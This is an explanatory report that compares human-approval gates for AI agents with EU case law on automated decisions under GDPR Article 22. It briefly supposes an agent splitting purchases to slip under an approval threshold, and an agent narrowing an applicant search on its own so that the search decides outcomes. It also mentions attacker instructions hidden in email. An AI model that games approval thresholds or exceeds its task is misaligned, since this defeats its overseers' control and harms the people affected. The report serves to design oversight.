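# Which AI Agent Actions Should Require Human Approval: A Comparison with the Law on Automated Decisions

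## What the law on automated decisions and approval rules for agents each decide

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Because an agent can send a message or spend money without further instruction, the people who build and use agents have to decide which actions it may take alone and which need human approval. Data protection law has dealt with a related problem for longer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes without real human involvement. Courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as a decision, how large its effect must be for the restriction to apply, and when a human's approval affects the decision.

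### Agents, tool calls and approval gates

A language model by itself produces only text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding software that lets it use tools, for example to search the web, read a calendar, send an email or delete a file. To use a tool, the model outputs a request, known as a tool call, that includes details such as an email's recipient, subject line and text. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly describes agentic AI as generative AI combined with extra tools and new ways of interacting with the world.

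One instruction can set off a long series of tool calls. The law firm Freshfields, in *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy. The agent reads calendars, queries other systems and writes to clients without a human deciding on each step. The user made one decision, at the start, and probably did not foresee most of the steps that followed.

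An approval gate is a point at which software holds an agent's proposed tool call, shows it to a person, and runs it only if that person approves. If a developer gated every call, users would face dozens of prompts for a single task and would likely stop reading them. The alternative is to gate only some calls, which requires someone to write down which ones.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR places most of its duties on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Lawyers call making such decisions automated decision-making (ADM). A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal position, such as the cancellation of a contract. The GDPR does not define "similarly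 significant", but recital 71 in its preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online with no human intervention. In this report, a "significant decision" is one that meets either standard.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which binds the controller whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the article reads like a right that the person must assert. The Court also held that the article applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. If any condition is not met, the rest of the GDPR still applies.

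The prohibition has three exceptions:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract between the person and the controller.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed to it.

People keep some protections when an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let them obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they must include the same three rights. The controller must also tell people that it is using automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. It may base one of these decisions on sensitive data,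 such as data on health, ethnic origin or religious belief, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and with safeguards in either case.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite the article to permit solely automated decisions under certain conditions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) described this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the European Union, did not accept the change. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that keeps the prohibition.

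A later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would nonetheless settle a doubt about the contract exception in favour of controllers. It would let a decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. Otherwise the exception would cover very little, because a lender, for example, can nearly always ask an employee to look at a loan application. None of this was law when the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

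### Three questions that both have to answer

The three conditions in Article 22 correspond to questions that designers of approval gates also face: what counts as a decision or an action, which ones matter enough to be covered, and what counts as human involvement.

**What counts as a decision or an action.** A bank's refusal of a loan is plainly a decision, but the credit score that led to it is harder to classify. The score is a preparatory step, meaning an automated output that comes before the formal decision and may in practice determine it. If the law covers only the formal decision, an organisation can automate every step that determines the outcome and have a human sign at the end. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice has read the word broadly enough to include some credit scores.

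Agents raise the same difficulty, but across more steps. A gate normally checks one tool call at a time, while the outcome a user cares about may depend on twenty. Reading a confidential file can be harmless, and so can emailing a colleague, but emailing the file's contents to an outsider can be a breach. A breach that is visible only when an action is considered with earlier ones is a cumulative violation, and a reviewer who sees only a single call will tend to miss it.

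Rules define which decisions or actions matter enough to be covered either by list or by principle. A list-based definition names them, for example hiring and lending, or deletions and payments. A principle-based definition sets a general test, such as significant effect or irreversibility, that someone must apply case by case. Article 22 is principle-based. Lists are easier to follow, and software can enforce them without judgement, but they leave out whatever their drafters did not think of. A principle can cover unforeseen cases, but each one has to be argued. The first to apply it is often the organisation that would have to pay for the human review or, for an agent, the model itself.

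Spain's data protection authority mixes the two. The AEPD, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), advises organisations to fix the points that need human approval at the design stage, and suggests four kinds:

- high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data, taking a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could create legal liability;
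- irreversible actions, with permanent deletion, sent communications and payments as the examples;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's area of work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

"High impact" is a general principle, while "payments" is an item on a list. The test for unusual behaviour compares an action with what the agent normally does, so it can flag a harmless action. The AEPD also repeats the "Rule of 2", a rule of thumb from computer security based on what an agent is able to do. Under this rule, an agent that takes in untrusted material, such as incoming email, and has access to sensitive information should not also be free to act without human supervision. Even a trivial reply to an email may therefore need approval, because the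 email could contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

Any rule with a threshold creates an incentive for threshold gaming, which means arranging or describing an activity so that it falls just outside the rule while its effect stays the same. For example, if hotel bookings above €500 need approval, someone can book a four-night stay costing €600 without approval by splitting it into four one-night bookings of €150. An employer can do something similar by calling a program that ranks employees a "support tool". An agent looking for the quickest way to finish a task may split a purchase simply because the smaller purchases go through, without any intent to evade the rule.

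A decision can be solely automated even if a human takes part, unless that involvement is meaningful. Meaningful involvement requires that someone with the information, competence and authority to change the decision reviews it before it takes effect. Human involvement is only nominal when a person formally approves the decision but has no real influence on the outcome. A clerk who confirms 300 refusals an hour is an obvious example, and a user who clicks "approve" under a line of code they cannot read is probably another.

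### Involvement before a decision and intervention after it

The law treats human review differently depending on whether it happens during or after the decision-making. The ICO's draft guidance on the UK GDPR, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), calls the first human involvement and the second human intervention. If human involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) do not apply, however serious the effects. Human intervention is a review of a solely automated significant decision, made at the request of the person affected. Both must be more than a token exercise.

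The ICO advises that spot-checking automated decisions does not meet the requirement for human intervention, because the person affected did not request the check. An organisation normally has up to a month to act on a request, so someone wrongly refused a loan may wait weeks for a human to look at the case.

Other texts use these terms less strictly, so when the human acts is a safer guide to the meaning than the word used. Recital 71 uses "human intervention" both for the human who is missing from an automated decision and for the one who reviews it later. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, calls processing automated when it happens without human intervention, which the UK regulator would call "involvement". The Spanish authority places its checkpoints for "human intervention" before an action.

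An approval gate applies before an agent acts. Agents have no close equivalent of the right to human intervention after a decision. The closest is an undo function, and the AEPD recommends that organisations consider whether they need ways to reverse certain actions, such as an agent's changes to personal data. This difference may explain why approval rules for agents give so much weight to irreversibility, which the text of Article 22 does not mention. Later review is most useful when the outcome can still be corrected. A bank can reconsider a refusal, but nobody can restore a permanently deleted file, so any useful check on the deletion has to come first.

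### Whom the rules protect

The two kinds of rule differ mainly in whom they protect. Article 22 protects the person the decision is about. Most approval gates protect the money, files and reputation of the user who gave the agent its task. The approval prompt appears on the user's screen, and the other people the action affects normally never see it. For example, the AEPD's fourth kind of checkpoint lets users set their own limits because they differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so the user's tolerance sets the limit even when the risk falls on someone else.

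Explicit consent under Article 22 also differs from approval of an agent's action. The person affected gives the consent, which allows a decision to be made without a human, while the agent's user gives the approval. For example, a manager's approval of an automated dismissal letter does not count as the employee's consent.

An action can be irreversible without being legally significant. An agent that deletes its user's only copy of a half-written novel has done permanent damage, but it has not made a decision about a person in the sense of Article 22 of the GDPR. Conversely, a bank could reverse an automatic refusal of a credit application the next morning, yet the GDPR gives such a refusal as an example of a significant decision. An approval rule that covered only irreversible actions would not require a human to approve that refusal.

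Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the Spanish authority's test for whether Article 22 applies is the effect of the decision and the degree of meaningful human intervention, however autonomous the technology is. Under that test, Article 22 will not cover much of what agents do, such as moving meetings or sorting files. The number of decisions it does cover may still grow, since the ICO lists more automated decision-making among the risks it expects as agents take on more complex tasks.

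Both kinds of rule can apply to a single approval prompt. If an agent proposes to reject a job applicant and a recruiter has to approve, the recruiter's review might count as the meaningful involvement that takes the decision outside Article 22. That depends on what the recruiter sees and is free to do. A prompt designed to prevent mistakes in the user's email will show the recipient and the text of the message, but the recruiter would need the application and the reasons for the applicant's score to judge whether the rejection is right.

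### A recruitment agency's agent

The following example involves both kinds of rule. A recruitment agency finds staff for client companies. One of its recruiters gives an AI agent the task of filling a vacancy, with access to the applicant database, the agency's email account, a payment card and its shared files. The agency has set one spending rule: any purchase above €100 needs a human's approval. In the course of the task the agent does five things:

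- (a) It scores 400 applicants and passes 40 of them to the recruiter.
- (b) It emails rejections to the other 360.
- (c) It buys six job advertisements at €80 each, €480 in all.
- (d) It deletes old applicant files.
- (e) It sends a client a summary file that it has built from confidential records.

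## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness to businesses such as banks. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if a bank decides afterwards whether to lend. Article 22 can therefore apply to a step that prepares for a later decision.

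### A refused loan and an unexplained score

A SCHUFA score is an estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA places the person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others in the group have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions about contracts.

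In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which declined in June 2020 to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22, given that lenders "draw strongly" on it.

### How the Court reached its result

The Court of Justice of the European Union examined the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. The first is that there must be a decision, and the Court looked at how the GDPR uses that word. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts that change their legal position, and under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

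The Court dealt with "solely automated" in a single paragraph. SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's economic situation or reliability, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as automated in its question. The Court was asking whether the score was automated, not whether the bank's refusal was. This matters because once the score is the decision, a bank employee who reads it is too late to take part in making it. The employee's judgement still matters, but only because it affects how much the score influences the outcome.

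The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that, in practice, banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The score therefore affects the person significantly. The Court held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

The Court then checked this reading against the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. It saw a risk of circumvention if the score were treated as only a preparatory act, because the scoring company would then escape Article 22 even though its score had determined the outcome.

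The right to an explanation would also have a gap. Only the controller that makes an automated decision has to explain its logic. If only the bank made the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but generally could not give it, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Because the prohibition applies whether or not anyone objects, SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions for any score that lenders use in this way. The Wiesbaden court thought only authorisation by law could apply. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has a section on scoring, which requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores calculated only from addresses. However, the section regulates the use of scores, not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with Article 22. The CJEU left that court to decide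 whether the section was a valid authorisation, and added that any such national law must also respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on when processing is lawful.

### How much reliance is enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave no percentage for how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Its phrases "draws strongly", "determining role" and "almost all cases" clearly cover a bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off, but they are harder to apply to a bank that refuses 70% of applicants with low scores after its staff have read each file.

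Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people with low scores. It refuses 196 of those 200, and it refuses 160 of the other 800 for reasons unrelated to the score. A good score does not guarantee a loan at this bank, so the bank could truthfully say it considers other factors, but those factors hardly ever change the result for people with low scores. The Court relied on a finding about insufficient scores, so considering other factors for applicants with good scores would probably not help the bank or the scoring company.

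A high refusal rate also does not prove that the bank relied on the score. People with low scores often have existing debts or missed payments, and a loan officer might refuse most of them on those grounds anyway. One way to test this would be to have loan officers assess a sample of files without the score. If they still refused 190 of the 200, the score would be changing few outcomes, but if they refused only 90, it would be changing about half. The Court did not ask for such evidence, because in a preliminary ruling it interprets the law and takes the facts from the national court.

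In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the Bird & Bird lawyers Boardman and Lölfing call the ruling's factual premise "questionable". In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors and not to decide on the score alone. If lenders give those other factors significant weight, the score falls outside Article 22. Boardman and Lölfing therefore expect the judgment to be hard to apply. They also reject the view that it affects every provider of predictive AI, since it concerns only outputs that carry heavy weight and can significantly affect people.

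The contract clause is a weak defence because it shows what the agency told lenders to do, while the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what they did. If the clause were enough, every scoring company could avoid Article 22 by adding one, which would be a simple form of threshold gaming.

Their point about uncertainty is stronger, because whether a score is a decision depends on the conduct of another company, which the scorer does not control and may not be able to observe. The same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank with an automatic cut-off, and only information when it goes to a bank whose staff weigh it against the rest of the file. The second bank could also introduce a cut-off later without telling the scorer.

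A scoring company can reduce this uncertainty by asking customers how they use its scores, or by requiring them to report how often they depart from the result a score suggests. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so a company that says its customers do not rely heavily on its scores would probably need evidence. The applicant is in a worse position, since a refusal letter rarely shows how much the score counted.

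### KSV1870 and the rejection within a minute

In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority applied the ruling to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency, after complaints brought with help from the privacy group noyb. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen describes the case. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The supplier used a KSV1870 score called the RiskIndicator. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection.

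Reliance was easier to establish here than in SCHUFA, because nobody at the supplier had weighed the score against anything else. The authority decided that the score was a decisive criterion and that KSV1870 had itself made an automated decision. None of the exceptions applied to KSV1870, because it had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the decision, and the consumer had not explicitly consented.

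The authority found that the supplier's automatic accept-or-reject process was also automated decision-making, but accepted that it was necessary for entering into a contract with the customer. It reprimanded the supplier for telling customers too little about the process and its logic, and found that KSV1870 had also breached its transparency duties.

One rejection therefore involved two automated decisions by two controllers, and only the supplier's was lawful under Article 22. The supplier may reject applicants automatically, but if it relies on an outside score, the agency supplying that score needs its own exception. The order against KSV1870 applies only to this complainant. According to datenschutz-notizen, it prohibits the agency from using their data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless they consent. Other consumers may have to bring their own complaints, although the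 authority's reasoning would apply equally to them.

The refusal to apply the contract exception to KSV1870 is open to argument. The exception in Article 22 requires a decision to be necessary for a contract between the person and "a data controller". An energy supplier is also a data controller, so KSV1870 could argue that its score was necessary for the supplier's contract. Boardman and Lölfing had noted after the SCHUFA ruling that a similar argument could be made for lenders. They were more doubtful about consent, because a person who refused would probably be worse off, so the consent would not be freely given or valid.

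Under the contract exception, the supplier must still provide human intervention if a rejected applicant asks for it. But an applicant who does not know the decision was automated is unlikely to ask, which is one reason the authority's findings on transparency matter.

### What a company has to explain

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September 2025 over automated rejections of credit card applications. The fine was for explaining the rejections poorly, not for automating them. Applicants who asked why they had been turned down received standard text instead of intelligible information about the logic, according to datenschutz-notizen.

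In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the CJEU had set out what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, which of her personal data the controller had used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed without one unpaid bill, but not to hand over a complex formula. The Court also rejected any blanket exception for trade secrets. A controller that relies on secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

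If OQ had been able to rely on this judgment in 2018, SCHUFA could not have ended the discussion by citing trade secrecy. The judgment also makes it somewhat easier to detect when a company relies on a score. A company that has to say what would have changed the result must first find out, and if only a different score would have changed it, the score was decisive.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

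The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under the same three exceptions. It would also have added that a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by a machine alone.

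Changing the form of the rule would have less effect than it might appear, because both versions allow automated decisions only when an exception applies. But the Court supported its broad reading of "decision" with the protective purpose of Article 22 and treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company could cite the new wording to argue for a narrower reading. The change to the contract exception would have a more immediate effect, because it would confirm for businesses in general what the Austrian authority accepted for one energy supplier, whose staff could have read the application.

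The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. White reports that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would have affected much more than automated decisions.

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, then changed course more than once on Article 22:

- In February 2026 they considered a first compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have gone, and the group welcomed this.
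- In April a second text, the compromise that keeps the prohibition, brought an amendment back in a weaker form. The Council of the European Union explained that it left the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR. The clarification about contracts moved to recital 38, which helps courts to interpret the article but is not itself a binding rule.
- In May a third text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gave people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, with the existing safeguards. Recital 38 kept the clarification about contracts and added that a controller should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

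The May wording may not be what the governments finally agreed, because a fourth text followed in June. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that their ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October and agreed a 179-page negotiating position two weeks later. He says the changes made in between included stronger protection for trade secrets and, in the GDPR part, a duty on the Commission to report on whether obligations are proportionate for small companies. Neither change concerns Article 22. A draft of the negotiating mandate had kept the clarification about contracts.

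Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the package proposed there. The Omnibus was still a proposal on 23 November, when Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reported on a speech by the responsible commissioner. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in the EU, although the United Kingdom has replaced it in its own version of the GDPR.

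The Commission's proposal and the Council's May text both leave "decision" undefined. Under either text, a credit score that determines the outcome could still count as a decision. KSV1870 would still have no contract with the people it scores. The clarification mainly helps companies that deal with the applicant directly, such as lenders and energy suppliers.

### When a human nearly always accepts an agent's recommendation

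In the recruitment example, the agent rejects 360 people whose applications the recruiter never sees, so the score determines their outcome. Under the Court's reasoning, the scoring in step (a) is probably already a significant decision, and the emails in step (b) only communicate it.

Suppose the agency now adds an approval gate before the emails go out. The recruiter sees a list of 360 names and scores, removes three and approves the rest. A human has approved every rejection, but 357 of the 360 low-scoring applicants (99%) were still rejected. If the score counts as the decision, the recruiter's approval comes after the decision has been made. The recruiter would have more influence by reading applications before the agent ranks them, or by reading a good share of the low-scoring ones without seeing their scores.

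Unlike in the SCHUFA case, the recruitment agency both scores and rejects the applicants, so it can be made to explain the score, and the gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller. Boardman and Lölfing suggest there may be room to treat situations without that gap differently. A court might then leave the score aside and look at the rejection as a whole, asking whether the recruiter's approval was real or only symbolic, as in the Uber and Ola rulings. The gap would return if the agent got its scores from an outside company that kept its method secret.

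A 99% acceptance rate looks bad for the agency on either approach, but the agent may be scoring applicants well, or the recruiter may have stopped reading. To find out, the agency could take 20 applicants whom another recruiter has already judged suitable, put them in the list with low scores, and check the result before any email goes out. If the recruiter overrides 18 of those scores, the acceptances elsewhere probably reflect real agreement, but if the recruiter overrides only one, the score is determining the outcome. This test measures how heavily the recruiter relies on the score, which the Court left vague. The agency can run it more easily than a credit agency can, because it has both the scores and the recruiter's responses.

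The agency has to place its gates before the agent starts work, but it can measure how far the recruiter relies on the agent only after they have worked together for a while. Reliance may also grow as the recruiter comes to trust the agent. A gate that gave the recruiter real influence in the first week may give very little by the tenth, which a check made only at launch would miss.

The determining step may also come before the score. To save time, the agent might search the applicant database only for people with at least five years' experience, without being asked to. Anyone with four years' experience would never receive a score, so the search would settle the outcome for them. The Court's reasoning suggests that the search would count as the decision, if losing the chance of the job is a significant effect. On another day the same agent might score everyone, so the agency cannot know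 in advance which tool call will matter most. An approval gate that covers only emails, payments and deletions would not stop the search, because the search only reads data.

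## The Uber and Ola rulings: when human review is only symbolic

The SCHUFA case was about whether a score counts as a decision. In a group of Amsterdam cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, closing a driver's account was plainly a decision, and Uber said its employees had reviewed each closure. The parties disputed whether these reviews made any difference. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that, for three of four drivers, Uber had not shown that they did.

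### Opposite results in early 2021

Drivers' organisations, including the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), brought the cases in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl, 2022), a survey of European case law, Uber did not appear in the first case, and the District Court gave judgment by default on 24 February 2021. Some accounts date the judgment to April because the press reported it then.

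The court ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers, who said an algorithm had dismissed them. It also annulled the automated decisions to end their contracts and deactivate their accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber later said it had not known about the case. Because Uber did not contest the drivers' claims, the judgment is a poor guide to how a court will treat a human review the company defends.

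On 11 March 2021 the same court ruled on two more cases brought against Uber and one against Ola. This time Uber defended its review. It explained that its risk team used software to detect possible fraud, and that it deactivated a driver only when two employees agreed. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the judge accepted this and concluded that the deactivation of four drivers was not solely automated. The court did not specify what would make such a review meaningful.

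Ola lost on one point. The court held that its automatic deductions and penalties fell under Article 22 of the GDPR and that Ola had to explain the logic behind them. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had recognised such a right to an explanation before. Vice reported that the drivers' groups were still concerned that the rulings put too much of the burden of proof on workers.

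### Which processes the Court of Appeal covered

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned most of this in three linked judgments. It held that the drivers, who were asking for information, were entitled to an explanation only of decisions that were solely automated and had a legal or similarly significant effect. It therefore had to examine the companies' systems one by one.

| Automated process | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
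|---|---|---|
| Permanent deactivation for fraud (Uber) | Not covered, because two employees decided | Covered for three of four drivers: it ended their contracts and their work through the app |
| Temporary blocking on suspicion of fraud (Uber) | Not covered: effect too small | Covered: a blocked driver cannot work |
| Fraud scores (Uber and Ola) | Not covered | Covered: a suspected driver could lose the account or stop receiving rides |
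| Deductions and penalties (Ola) | Covered | Covered: they reduced the driver's income |
| Matching drivers with passengers (Uber and Ola) | Not covered: effect too small | Covered: it determined how much work a driver got |
| Fares (Uber) and bonuses (Ola) | Not covered: effect too small | Covered: they determined what a driver earned |
| "Guardian" safety alerts (Ola) | Not covered | Not covered: they only notified staff |

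*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) also lists driver rating among the processes that the Court of Appeal treated as automated decisions.

Both courts relied on the same European guidelines, under which the relevant factors are whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged, and whether it excludes people. Hiessl explains that they reached different results because the Court of Appeal considered how the systems affected drivers' ability to make a living from the work. Losing one ride makes little difference to a driver's income, but the matching system allocates every ride, so over a month it largely determines what the driver earns.

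An approval gate that checks one tool call at a time could likewise pass thousands of small actions that together decide someone's income.

The Guardian system fell outside Article 22 because a person received its output before any decision was made. It flagged irregularities that might indicate a safety problem, and a member of staff then phoned to check. Hiessl suggests this is comparable to meaningful human involvement. Ola's fraud score also flagged people, but Ola could quietly stop offering rides to a driver it suspected.

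### What Uber did and did not show about its reviewers

Uber described its procedure to the Court of Appeal in some detail. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that software called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud. The team worked in Kraków and, according to Uber, investigated every case manually.

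The Court drew on the same guidelines to require that a reviewer be qualified, informed and competent to make a decision that takes all the relevant information into account. By that standard, it found that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". This overturned the District Court's finding, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

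**Competence.** Uber described the reviewers to the District Court as a specialised team, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021). That description does not show what the team's members know about fraud, how long they have for each case or whether they can overrule the software without consequences.

In its protocols, Uber told reviewers to look beyond the software's signal, but it did not explain how they had influenced the result for these drivers. A protocol is evidence of what a company told its staff to do, much like the contract clauses instructing lenders not to rely on a credit score alone.

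The Court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted drivers 1, 2 and 4 or let them give their side. Uber's deactivation messages did not specify what the drivers had done. The Court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists this among the Court's considerations.

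Driver 3 lost on the same point. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and the Court found that this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. The interview gave the reviewer information that the software did not have, and it gave Uber specific evidence to cite. It is not conclusive evidence, since a company can interview a driver after it has already decided to close the account.

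Two decisions elsewhere in Europe help show when a process counts as solely automated. The Italian data protection authority rejected the delivery company Glovo's argument that its system was not solely automated because humans had set the parameters in advance and could correct the results. Corrections affected only a small minority of riders. In Germany, the Hanover Administrative Court considered software that Amazon uses to draft feedback for warehouse workers. It found that the feedback process was not solely automated because supervisors could choose whether to use the drafts.

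A user who writes instructions at the start of a task and then leaves the agent to apply them to 400 people is in Glovo's position. A user who can rewrite or discard a message the agent has drafted is closer to Amazon's supervisors, provided that freedom exists in practice. In SCHUFA, the Advocate General, who advises the EU's top court, thought a decision should count as fully automated if internal guidelines virtually force a human to rubber-stamp it.

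### Who had to prove what

A driver in Manchester cannot know what two employees in Kraków did before closing the driver's account. If the driver had to prove that no real review took place, the company could win by saying nothing about it.

The Court of Appeal dealt with this through Dutch procedural law. The drivers first had to make a plausible case that meaningful review was missing. They could draw on their own experience, for example by saying that nobody had heard them before the decision. Uber then had to rebut this, and the Court set a demanding standard because only Uber had the details. Uber did not meet that standard, so the Court could treat the drivers' claim as proven.

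A driver who offers nothing still loses, so this is not quite a reversal of the burden of proof. Lecture slides on the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2023) nonetheless raise the question of whether one of the three judgments partly reversed the burden. The rule comes from national law, so a court in another country might require more from the worker. Hiessl still considers the rule important, because workers in similar cases will often know nothing about the company's review but will know whether anyone spoke to them.

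On the Court's reading, a company that can prove its human review was real avoids Article 22 and also does not have to explain the algorithm to the person. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the judgments, criticises that result because people also have an interest in an explanation when a human takes the final decision but an algorithm played a crucial part. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in such a case in 2020.

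### The €584,000 penalty

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors it had taken into account and how much weight each carried overall, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons for the decision. It rejected Uber's trade secrets argument because Uber could have disclosed part of the information, which made withholding all of it disproportionate.

Uber responded with more information about its human review. On 5 October 2023 the District Court ruled that this information did not comply with the order in the case of two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. It held that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day, and that the sum would keep growing. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, quotes the judge as saying that Uber may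 have been deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

Once the Court had found the human review symbolic, the reasons for the dismissals had to come from the fraud detection system. Uber's response gave more detail about the reviewers in Kraków, which could not explain the dismissals.

### Later action against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that passed on the original complaint, explains that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". This finding, which concerns absent rather than symbolic review, covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The notice does not list permanent deactivation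 for fraud, where Uber had its two reviewers.

Uber said it would appeal. It disputes the finding on ratings and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On appeal, Uber may again have to show what its reviewers did.

The 2023 judgments did not decide whether Uber's matching and pricing are lawful, because the drivers had asked only for information about them. The foundation WIE International has since brought a collective action asking a Dutch court to stop both. According to its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, consultants it hired made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

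### The Dutch authority's guidance

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also advises organisations on how to avoid symbolic review. In October 2024 it took the view that public bodies do not need specific legislation to use software that selects people for closer checks, provided that meaningful human intervention follows and the body has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassesses it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

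On paper, Uber's fraud procedure had the same structure: software selected drivers, and people then investigated them. But Uber lacked evidence that those people had really investigated.

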